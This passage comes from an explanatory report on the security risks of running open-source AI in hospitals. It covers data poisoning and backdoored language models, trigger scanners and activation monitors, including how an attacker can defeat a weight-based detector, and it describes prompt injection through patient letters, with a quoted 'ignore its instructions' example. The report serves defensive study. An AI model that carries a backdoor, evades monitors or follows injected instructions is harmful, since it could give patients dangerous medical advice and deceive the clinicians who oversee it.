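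The most direct fix is for package developers to stop keeping permanent publishing tokens. PyPI has required a second login step for publishers since the start of 2024, but an attacker with a stolen token can publish without it. With PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, the build service proves its identity to PyPI at each release and receives a token that soon expires. LiteLLM and telnyx have adopted it since the attacks.

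Trusted Publishers works with only four build platforms, and it doesn't help if the attacker controls the build, as in four of Valsorda's 18 cases. PyPI therefore also recommends that a person approve each release, which slows small projects with few maintainers. A hospital can't require volunteers to do any of this, but before depending on a package, it can check how the developers publish it. Releases made through Trusted Publishers can carry a signed record of their origin, which makes the check easier.

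## Tampering with a model's training or weights

Someone who interferes with a model's training, or alters its weights afterwards, can change what it writes without touching any code. File scanners and package checks look for harmful code, so they would not detect the change. A hospital's record assistant could therefore give dangerous answers even if the hospital kept the model in a numbers-only file, loaded it with fully patched software and installed only clean packages.

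An attacker can tamper with a model at each stage of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, much of which the developer copies from the public web. An attacker can plant text where the developer's software will collect it, which security researchers call data poisoning. Later, fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, chosen to turn the model into an assistant or teach it a speciality such as radiology. An attacker might slip bad examples into somebody else's fine-tuning data, but it is simpler to download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to misbehave and publish the result as an improved version.

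An attacker can also edit particular weights without training the model further. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the open-weight model GPT-J that spread misinformation when certain words came up. Its makers put it on Hugging Face to show how users might unknowingly adopt such a model. The demonstration is evidence that a public site can host a tampered model, but not that anyone has harmed a patient with one.

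Poisoned documents can cause a model to make errors without changing its weights. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows radiology reports that researchers reworded to describe a normal heart as mildly enlarged. A model that searches those reports may repeat the error, and replacing the model with a clean copy would not help.

### Planted triggers and general damage

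Some tampering makes a model worse on a whole subject. For example, a model that has learned false claims about vaccines will repeat them to anyone who asks, so testers can find the fault by asking enough questions about vaccines. A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Without the trigger, the model answers about as well as a clean one.

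Testers can't realistically guess a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mostly with a small model whose vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases and about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

A backdoor's trigger can be ordinary context rather than a strange phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments that used triggers such as the current year in the model's instructions. A model with a backdoor triggered by the year could pass a hospital's acceptance tests in December and start misbehaving in January.

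Researchers have planted backdoors in models for hospital and security tasks. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers BadCLM, an attack on four clinical models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored models that could use tools scored less than 1% lower on a general conversation test.

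An attacker who plants a trigger phrase in a model still has to get that phrase into a prompt. With the record assistant, this doesn't require a login, because the assistant reads letters from outside clinics. A filter that searches for instructions would not flag such a letter, since the trigger could be two ordinary words.

### False medical text in 0.001% of the training data

Alber and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack in a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models, with false medical articles written by an AI model. They compared models trained on this text with models trained on the original, then reduced the share of false text step by step, looking for the point at which the harm disappeared.

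Some harm remained even when only 0.001% of the tokens were false. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that harmful content rose by 4.8% when they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false vaccine articles that cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at the same 0.001% level.

Neither figure means much without a clean model's error rate, since clean models also make mistakes. The 4.8% is also ambiguous. If it is relative to the clean model's rate, the poison added about one harmful answer for every 21 the model would have given anyway. If it means percentage points, the poison added about five harmful answers for every 100 answers, which is much worse.

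According to NYU Langone Health, where one of the researchers works, such text could reach a real developer if an attacker put false articles on websites when web crawlers are due to collect them. The articles would be placed in a part of the page that human visitors don't see. The hospital names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets, but the researchers' statement about Llama 2, as quoted by TechSpot, is an estimate that an attack would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

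The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the open-source benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models, according to the researchers' summary in *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. This is probably because the benchmarks are fixed sets of questions spread across medicine, while the false text covered a few topics. If one question in 50 concerned vaccines and poisoning made the model fail an extra tenth of those, its total score would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. The benchmarks may also miss errors because choosing an answer from a list is easier than writing a paragraph without a false claim.

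Saint-Luc tests new models on medical exam questions, which have the same weakness. It also tests them on its own tasks and in trials with physicians. These are closer to real use, but they would reveal the damage only if someone happened to ask about the poisoned topic and noticed the error.

### What 250 documents can do

The estimate for Llama 2 assumes that an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the training text. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the models in the vaccine experiment, so the estimated number of false articles is also 20 times as high. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the fixed-share assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) and found it wrong for a simple backdoor. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

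The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models were trained on much more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary writing, then a made-up keyword, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

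Each model was given 300 passages with and without the keyword, and its continuations were scored for perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. An average rise of 50 with the keyword meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the keyword was absent. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

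The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, at 20 tokens per parameter | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Poisoned text, 250 × 1,680 | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| One poisoned token in about | 29,000 | 619,000 |

If the share had been what mattered, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smaller one.

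The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. So a hospital that fine-tunes a model on text from many clinics can't rely on the size of its collection to dilute a few dozen poisoned entries. The tampering is also hard to detect with benchmarks. When the team planted the German trigger in Pythia, an openly documented model, none of its scores on eight standard tests changed by more than one percentage point.

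Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or switch off a model's safety training. The largest model in the experiment is also about an eighteenth of the size of Saint-Luc's Qwen3-235B. The result does not show that 250 false articles would change a large model's answers about vaccines, because false claims about vaccines compete with a great deal of correct writing, whereas no other text competes with a made-up keyword.

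Later training may also remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on examples that answered German questions in English. With 100 examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced the rate almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they could choose examples that directly contradicted it. This is harder for a developer who doesn't know what the planted behaviour is, and earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, especially in larger models.

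### Searching for the trigger

The operator of an open-weight model can look at its internal calculations, which a customer of a closed service usually can't. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced research on a scanner for such models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines how it works:

1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text that it memorised in training, which may include poisoned examples.
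2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in that text.
3. It adds each fragment to prompts and ranks the fragments by how abnormally the model's output and attention change. (Attention is the part of the calculation that decides how much each token influences the others.)

The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. This is a large improvement on an earlier public contest, where, as Khilar recounts, a leading method recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly the same as random guessing. But the scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases and may miss a trigger that depends on context. It also needs the model to have memorised the poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran the scanner on their own backdoored model and found only weak signs of memorisation.

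A cruder search needs only the ability to send prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, in the hope of hitting the backdoor's trigger. On a backdoored Qwen-3 model, this found 10 triggers in 142 tries, while repeating one fixed prompt found none. Neither method found a trigger in one of the six backdoored models. On clean models, the loop produced 2 false triggers in 1,185 tries (0.17%), both in Llama 3.2.

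### Watching the model's internal activity

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. A triggered prompt, meaning one that contains a backdoor's trigger, may produce unusual activations, so a monitor on the hospital's inference server could check the activations for each incoming prompt. Researchers usually score such monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. In controlled experiments, simple monitors have scored above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors.

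Those results depend heavily on the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors on a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, and all scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. The paper then tested a model trained to misbehave when a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. Two established detectors fell to roughly chance, while the paper's new method remained nearly perfect. In a hospital, the equivalent trigger might be a patient's diagnosis or a doctor's department.

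A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise an impractical number of false alarms, depending on the score chosen as its threshold. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set its threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of about 5% and measured 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models. It studied a less common type of model, but its rates allow a rough estimate. Saint-Luc's assistant handled 14,910 conversations in about half a year. If each had contained a single prompt, such a monitor would have flagged about 780 to 1,130 of them with no backdoor present, and staff would probably have stopped reading the alerts.

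A method that detects a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) isolated internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the planted behaviour. After Khilar restored the original values of every weight his method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An operator who finds a backdoor should discard the model instead of trying to repair it.

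### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

A hospital that wants the developer's unmodified model can easily check a file by comparing its fingerprint with the one the developer published. If they match, nobody has altered the weights since publication, although a match, like a signature, doesn't prove that the model behaves well. The check doesn't work for a fine-tuned version, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too.

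Khilar's method looks for the kind of change that a trigger would cause. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the remaining differences in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Most of this has nothing to do with a backdoor. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produced token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar takes several clean fine-tunes as a baseline and gives each token a standard score:

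z = (suspect's score − average score of the clean fine-tunes) ÷ their standard deviation

The method identifies the token with the highest z as a suspected part of the trigger, without running the suspect model. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". It named a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors and, after an adjustment for differences in how the models were trained, flagged none of six clean models.

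But Khilar also found a way to defeat his own method. An attacker who knew the formula could penalise high scores during training, and the method then detected nothing while the backdoor still worked every time. The 14 models also had only a few hundred million parameters each, and similar methods have done worse on larger models. Khilar cites a detector whose AUROC-type score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

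Haselhorst and colleagues compare models' behaviour instead of their weights. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't include the trigger, the imitation should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. They then give the imitation and the suspect a wider range of prompts and list those on which the two differ most. They tested the method on models of around 7 billion parameters.

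The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter, on a scale where 1 is ideal and shuffling the prompts gave 0.18. It scored 0.40 for a backdoor triggered by a fixed deployment phrase, against 0.17 for shuffling. The method also ranked politically sensitive prompts well above chance in a released Qwen model, whose hidden behaviour, if that is the right term, came from its developer. The output is a list for a person to read, so there is no alarm rate. The researchers deliberately included some prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, but a hospital's collection might not.

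Every comparison of this kind checks a copy against the original model, so if somebody poisoned the original's pretraining text, an exact copy will have the same backdoor and still pass.

### How much a clean result is worth

The published false-alarm rates rest on few models. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still produce the reported result of no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). With Khilar's six clean models, a scanner with a 39% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms about as often.

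A clean result does lower the probability of a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 poisoned models, or about 12%. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 models of the type a hospital wants is poisoned and the scanner never raises false alarms, then out of 10,000 models it would pass all 9,900 clean ones and about 12 of the 100 poisoned ones. The chance that a model which passed is poisoned would be about 1 in 800, down from 1 in 100.

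That improvement applies only to backdoors like the 41 in the test. If an attacker designed a backdoor to evade the scanner, the miss rate could approach 100%, and the hospital would learn almost nothing from the scan. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, for some types of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, and Khilar cites an argument that a backdoor installed through poisoned training examples is easier to recover. Scanning can therefore still be useful, but it can't provide a general guarantee. A trigger scan would also miss the general damage that Alber and colleagues caused, because that damage has no trigger.

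Alber and colleagues proposed checking the answers instead. Their program compares the medical statements in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores established facts as links between items such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone Health reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, in near real time on ordinary computers. It works with any model and can flag an error whatever its cause, so it could also catch accidental errors. However, it would still miss about 8 in 100 harmful statements, and a database of general medical facts can't show that the assistant left out a patient's penicillin allergy, because nothing in that answer would be false.

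## Patient records inside an open-source AI application

Suppose the patient once developed a rash after taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and an outside clinic described it in a letter. To answer the doctor's question, the record assistant has to copy that letter out of the record system and pass it through several programs. Some copies disappear within seconds, while others may last for years, and a different set of people can read each one.

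### One letter's path through the assistant

| Where the letter goes | Who can read it there | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Record system | Staff whose role allows it; database administrators | The original, for as long as the hospital keeps the record |
| Document converter | Administrators of that machine | Temporary files and converted text |
| Search index, if patient records go into one | Anyone who can query the index directly | Copies of the text, until someone deletes or rebuilds the index |
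| Prompt | Administrators of the application, gateway and inference server | Log entries, if any of these programs records prompts |
| Model | Administrators of the inference server | Cached results in memory; the weights don't change |
| Logs and feedback | Support staff, developers, auditors | Questions, answers and comments, until someone deletes them |
| Chart | Everyone who can open the patient's chart | Any text the doctor pastes in and signs |

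At Saint-Luc, Epic's access token lets the assistant fetch only what the doctor could open. The token doesn't control access to the letter once it is in the prompt. The gateway and the inference server then handle the letter with their own permissions, and a server administrator with no right to open the chart may be able to read it there.

Saint-Luc avoids one of the copies by collecting the patient's documents afresh for each question and using its search indexes only for hospital procedures and medical literature. The search module for OpenMRS, documented in OpenMRS's *Chart Search AI Module*, indexes patient records, starting the first time someone opens a patient's chart. If the clinic connects an outside search engine, one shared index holds the text of every indexed patient. OpenMRS's user roles don't protect that index, so the search engine needs its own login. The module's instructions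 for trying this on a developer's machine include turning off the search engine's security features, and copying those settings to a clinic's server would be dangerous.

An index can also become outdated. The module updates it whenever staff change a patient's data, but if the search engine is unreachable, the module logs the error and doesn't retry. The chart would then show a corrected allergy, for example, while the index still held the old one.

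It is less clear what patient information the logs keep. Griot and colleagues write that the Saint-Luc assistant stores no data persistently beyond the user's session, yet they logged 1,630 messages during the pilot and later sorted all 14,910 hospital-wide conversations by purpose. Both statements can be true if "data" means only the records that the assistant fetches, but doctors' questions and the model's answers also contain patient information, as do the comments doctors leave when they rate an answer. Comments from the pilot mention one patient's hormone therapy for breast cancer and another's chemotherapy, and the researchers redacted some surgical details before publishing them.

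The researchers suggest making up for the lack of feedback by checking samples of conversations, which requires the hospital to store them temporarily. Deleting conversations immediately protects privacy but prevents the hospital from finding out later why the assistant gave a wrong answer. Keeping conversations for a short, fixed period and letting few people read them is a sensible compromise.

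The last copy of a patient's information goes back into the chart, in notes the model helped to write. About a fifth of the hospital-wide conversations (3,086) were about writing notes. Once a doctor signs such a note, everyone with access to the chart can read it, and the assistant may retrieve it as a source for later answers. In the pilot, the model once said that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, although the record didn't mention this. The physician said it was true but not yet written down. If it had been false and a tired doctor had signed a note containing it, later answers could have cited a genuine signed note as support for the error.

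### Thirty-eight flaws in OpenEMR

All of this assumes that the record system itself keeps strangers out. AISLE (2026), which sells AI-based code analysis, announced in April that its analyser had found 38 flaws with CVE numbers in OpenEMR. These are ordinary flaws in ordinary software, and AI was involved only in finding them.

AISLE lists all 38 in a longer account, which gives these totals:

| Type of flaw | Number | Severity | What went wrong |
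|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty authorization | 24 | 1 critical, 11 high, 12 medium | OpenEMR didn't properly check whether the user was allowed to see or change something |
| Cross-site scripting | 9 | 3 high, 6 medium | Text entered by one user could run as code in another user's browser |
| SQL injection | 2 | 2 critical | Text from a request became part of a database query |
| Path traversal | 2 | 2 medium | A file path could lead outside the permitted folder |
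| Session timeout | 1 | 1 high | A user could avoid the automatic logout |

Two of the flaws have the maximum severity score of 10.0. One, CVE-2026-24898, let anyone obtain a practice's access tokens for MedEx, an outside service connected to OpenEMR, without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24898 Detail*, an attacker could use the tokens to extract patient data and act on the MedEx platform in the practice's name. Wiz's *CVE-2026-24898* lists scores of 9.8 from NVD and 10.0 from GitHub's advisory. The difference probably depends on whether the scorer counts harm to MedEx as harm to a separate system, as MITRE's *OpenEMR has an Unauthenticated MedEx Token Disclosure* (2026) does.

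The other 10.0 flaw was in the interface that other programs use to request patient data. A request could specify how to sort the results, and OpenEMR put that text straight into a database query. Anyone with a valid access token could read any table, including the one with users' scrambled passwords. If the database account could also read and write files, the attacker could run code on the server. The third critical flaw, in the immunisation search, had similar effects.

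Some of the lower-rated flaws could hurt patients more directly. *CVE-2026-25744*, an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, describes a flaw that let a logged-in user with permission to write visit notes overwrite any patient's vital signs. The flaw has a moderate score of 6.5, partly because it didn't let anyone read data. But a false blood pressure reading can lead to the wrong treatment, and a practice that patched only critical flaws would have left this one open.

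Several of the cross-site scripting flaws let text that a patient entered in the online portal run as code in a clinician's or administrator's browser. A clinic's letter crosses the same kind of trust boundary when the record assistant reads it.

AISLE began its analysis in mid-December 2025 and sent its first reports in mid-January. OpenEMR released most of the repairs in version 8.0.0 on 11 February 2026 and the rest in three patch releases in March. OpenEMR (2026) told users to upgrade by 1 March to keep their system's certification. NVD published the MedEx flaw two days after that deadline, so a practice that met it was safe from that flaw but still exposed to the vital signs flaw until it installed 8.0.0.2.

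A practice can check the number of flaws and the repaired versions in public advisories, but other figures, such as the 100,000 providers and 200 million patients said to use OpenEMR, come from AISLE itself. AISLE also calls all 38 flaws "critical" in its press release, but rates only three of them critical in its own list. It compares its result with a 2018 audit in which a human team disclosed 23 flaws, but the totals don't show which method is better, because the code had changed and the flaws differ in severity.

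OpenEMR's maintainers can repair only the published code, and each practice's own copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it. HIPAA Journal's *AI Analysis Identifies 38 Flaws in OpenEMR Platform* is therefore too generous in reporting that the maintainers fixed the flaws before anyone could exploit them. The audit also didn't find every flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39932*, published in August 2026, describes another critical one, in versions up to 8.2.0, that lets an administrator run commands on the server.

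AISLE also found two flaws, neither involving AI, in how OpenEMR handles DICOM, the standard format for medical scans. One was a missing authorization check in the image viewer, and the other was a path traversal when OpenEMR packed scans into an archive. A hospital that adds an AI toolkit for reading scans keeps any such flaws in its record system and also takes on the risks of loading model files. MONAI, a widely used open-source toolkit of this type, is built on PyTorch, so the precautions for pickle files apply to models shared for it.

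### When an AI feature has the same access

If a practice adds a chatbot to OpenEMR and lets it use OpenEMR's own database account, the chatbot can read every patient's record. The checks on what each user may see are in OpenEMR, not in the database, so the chatbot would bypass them and its developers would have to write their own.

Such a chatbot makes an old flaw worse in two ways. An attacker who breaks into the database through OpenEMR would also find the chatbot's saved conversations and any search index it keeps there. An attacker who finds a flaw in the chatbot's packages, such as those in the earlier section on LiteLLM, would get the database account's rights without needing a flaw in OpenEMR.

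A safer design gives the AI feature no access rights of its own. *Open-source ambient AI scribe built on the OpenEMR REST API* presents a volunteer's project that drafts notes from recorded consultations and sends every request to OpenEMR with the signed-in user's token. If someone manipulates the model, it can access only what that user can. The developer still warns against using it with real patients because the recordings and transcripts go to an outside model provider.

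The record system still has to enforce the limits of a user token. AISLE found that when an application requested a patient's care team, OpenEMR returned the care teams of all patients, even if the token covered only one. An assistant that used this function would have received other patients' data and might have put it into the prompt, even without an attack. Similarly, if a practice had let a model record vital signs and the model had supplied the wrong identifier, the vital signs flaw would have caused OpenEMR to overwrite another patient's reading.

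*Why Trust Your Agent* (2026) points out that older attacks, such as data tampering and SQL injection, can also turn into prompt injection when an application builds its prompts from the affected data. An attacker who can change one free-text field in a chart can mislead the assistant without direct access to the model, because the assistant will read that field the next time a doctor asks about the patient.

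### OpenMRS and its search module

By April 2026, OpenMRS's developers had published the code for a planned, optional AI search module but had not released a finished version. The module picks the records most relevant to a clinician's question, gives them to a language model and returns an answer with numbered sources.

By default, the module runs MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google, on the clinic's own server. The model file is about 2.5 gigabytes, and the whole system needs 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. The original plan ruled out sending patient data to outside services such as OpenAI's, but in the finished code an administrator can change one setting to point the module at another server, including OpenAI's.

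The module normally sends the model up to ten records instead of the whole chart, which limits what any one prompt exposes but may leave out something important. On the developers' test set of 153 records, the default search method found on average about 75% of the relevant records. For questions that name a category, such as allergies, the module includes every record of that type, so the penicillin question should be safer than a vaguer one.

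Access control is weak by default. Any user with the module's AI privilege can ask about any patient, unless the clinic's programmers add a rule that limits queries, for example to the user's own location or care team. That may suit a small clinic where everyone treats everyone, but in a large hospital a curious employee could look up a colleague. An audit log records the queries and deletes entries after 90 days. The log can miss queries, because the module still returns an answer if it fails to write the log entry.

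OpenMRS publishes its process for handling security flaws. Anyone can report one by email or through GitHub's private form, and a group of trusted community members rates it and assigns people to fix it. The target is 90 days for critical flaws, 180 for high and medium ones and a year for low ones. The group then emails the organisations it knows are running the software, up to two weeks before it publishes the advisory. OpenMRS doesn't pay for reports, though the NSF now funds some of its security work.

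These OpenMRS targets are longer than the 20 hours attackers took to reach Sysdig's Langflow decoys, but the two periods aren't directly comparable. The targets cover the time before most people know about a flaw, while the 20 hours began with the public advisory. The more serious gap comes after publication, because OpenMRS says it doesn't run anyone's clinic system, so each clinic or its contractor has to install the repair. Clinics that aren't on the mailing list get no early warning.

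OSV's *CVE-2026-40076* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in the OpenMRS core. OpenMRS accepts add-on modules as archive files, and a crafted archive could write files outside its own folder and then run code on the server. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4, even though the attacker needs a highly privileged account. It affects all versions up to 2.7.8, and versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.5. The search module requires 2.8.0 or later, so a clinic that upgraded from an older version to one from 2.8.0 to 2.8.5 just to try the AI feature would still have had the flaw.

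### Instructions hidden in a patient's documents

Prompt injection can come from the person using the assistant or from a document the assistant reads. In an example from *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a user tells a hospital model to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV. This attack works only if the application gives the model access to those patients' records. Saint-Luc's model receives only the selected patient's records, so it cannot produce such a list.

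Limiting the model to one patient's records doesn't protect it from instructions inside those records. The outside clinic's letter might contain a sentence telling the assistant to report no drug allergies, written by someone at the clinic or by an attacker who got into its system. The doctor might never read that sentence, and the assistant's answer would look normal.

Researchers have measured how often attacks of this general type succeed. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with an unsafe treatment for the attacker to promote, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. They ran every scenario three times on each model with an attack and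 three times without:

- 12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs = 108 conversations with an attack
- the same number without one, making 216 in total

In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message when the patient asked for treatment. Some of the instructions cited invented studies or guidelines. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 conversations without an attack (3.7%). The unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%) when the patient asked about safety and follow-up.

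The published breakdown by harm level is less reliable than the total. The scenario list has five "extremely high" harm scenarios, which should give 45 attacked conversations, but the results include only 36. This doesn't affect the total.

The researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three stronger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe advice every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it four times. Fifteen conversations is a small sample, and all three companies have since released newer models.

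These rates can't be applied directly to Saint-Luc's letters. The models were closed commercial ones, and the false text was placed in the patient's own message, which a model has good reason to follow, to represent an attack by malicious code in the user's browser. A model may be less likely to follow false text in a retrieved document, or more likely if the document looks like an official guideline.

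*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested both routes on 13 open-weight models, including two versions of MedGemma. Most of its 9,697 test items are harmless or borderline questions for comparison. Attacks appear in 1,226 items, 644 in the user's question and 582 in a document supplied to the model, such as a false guideline update. Another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Answers that scored 2 or more counted as successful attacks, and 3 or more as serious clinical harm.

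Attacks hidden in documents produced a larger share of moderately harmful answers than attacks in the question did, and defences that lowered the attacks' success rate didn't always lower the rate of serious harm. A hospital that tests a filter only by counting successful attacks could therefore choose one that stops many minor errors but misses the dangerous ones.

The exact harm rates are uncertain because only 72.8% of the scoring model's 8,515 judgments were readable. Lee, Jang and Choi cautiously counted the other 2,300 or so as unsafe, which could make formatting failures look like harm, so they also published figures without them. The test also starts after the search, with the false document already in front of the model, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could get one there. This matters less for the record assistant, because it reads up to ten of the patient's latest outside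 documents regardless of the question.

OpenMRS's module shows how limited the usual defences are. It rejects clinicians' questions that contain phrases typical of an attack, but a hostile sentence would more likely be in the chart. It also forces the model to answer in a fixed structure, which OpenMRS calls the primary protection. That prevents many kinds of misuse, but a false statement about allergies can still fit the structure. *Why Trust Your Agent* makes the similar point that an attack can influence decisions even when the output has to follow a set format. The module's injection tests run without a language model, so they can check how the module cleans its input but not whether the model follows any hostile instructions that remain.

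Limiting what the assistant can do is more dependable. Saint-Luc's system has no internet access, searches a local copy of the medical literature and opens only approved links, so a hostile letter has few ways to send patient data out. The letter could still make an answer wrong. The list of sources beside each answer can help the doctor catch the error, but only if the doctor reads the letter.

### What a trained model can remember about patients

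Answering a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so Saint-Luc's Qwen3 will not retain the amoxicillin letter unless someone trains it on the letter. But the hospital bought its server partly to fine-tune smaller models for its own tasks, and a model trained on patient records may store parts of them in its weights.

*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies a standard definition of extractable text to patient records. Suppose a patient's record contains a passage p of k tokens, followed directly by a passage s. Then s is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces s when it is given p and always chooses the most likely next token. For example, p might be the beginning of an admission note and s the diagnosis.

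Models can memorise names even when their training task doesn't involve producing names. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies models trained on tasks such as sorting notes into categories, where personal details appear only in the input. The researchers prompt a model with the exact words that came before a name in the training data and check whether it continues with the name. They only need to be able to send prompts, without access to the weights. Cleverer prompts can extract more, so the researchers treat the result as roughly the least that an attacker could get.

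In such a test, the attacker already has part of the note. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming this and for concentrating on word-for-word copying. A test for copying misses diagnoses that a model reveals in different words, and it counts sentences that appear in thousands of notes and reveal nothing about any patient. The paper therefore measures disclosed diagnoses and separates text that identifies a patient from standard phrases.

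A correct prediction doesn't prove that a model memorised a patient's record either. If a model predicts that a patient with diabetes takes metformin, it may have learned only that most such patients do. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) therefore compares patients whose records were in the training data with patients whose records were not. It tests a model that predicts the next events in a health record, at three stages of training. The model reconstructed the rest of a patient's record better when given more of the history, but it did almost as well for patients outside the training data. Prompts unique to one patient's history didn't make it disclose depression more often than expected. None of the attacks tested reliably reconstructed an individual patient's record.

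They did find weak memory of planted data across the group as a whole. They gave patients random labels that a model could not work out from medical knowledge, trained it on the labelled records and checked whether it remembered the labels. Such a result can mean little for an individual patient. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, each with one of two random labels, a model with no memory would get about 5,000 right, give or take 50. A model that got 5,300 right would almost certainly have remembered something, but its guess about any one patient would still be wrong 47% of the time.

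The labels were artificial, so the finding doesn't show that the original model leaks clinical facts. The researchers say that longer training might change the result, and they haven't yet measured the effect of model size or the number of patients. A small model that a hospital trains repeatedly on a few hundred notes could therefore behave differently.

Until someone has tested that case, a hospital would be wise to treat any model it trains on patient records like a patient record, and not publish the weights. For the record assistant, though, the prompt is the larger risk because it contains the actual letter, and anyone who can read the server's logs can read the letter there without extracting it from the model.

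### Keeping the model inside the hospital

The main argument for running an open-weight model locally is that the hospital doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. For some hospitals, this is decisive. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study by researchers at Lausanne University Hospital, considered only open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters because rules prevented the researchers from sending patient data to outside services and their computers couldn't handle much larger models. The study tested the models on hospital data but did not deploy them in practice.

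Open-source code doesn't guarantee that patient data stays inside the hospital. The OpenEMR note-drafting project is open source but sends recordings to an outside company. OpenMRS's module can send data out or keep it in the hospital, depending on a setting. A hospital has to check where the prompts go and block outgoing connections it doesn't need.

The cost of running an AI assistant in-house is mostly staff, because the hospital takes on much of the patching that a vendor hosting the model could otherwise do. Staff have to watch for flaws in the inference server, the gateway, the converter and hundreds of packages, and install fixes quickly without breaking a tool that doctors use every day. They also have to test the model. MedGemma's licence, for instance, requires validation before clinical use, even at a clinic with one technician.

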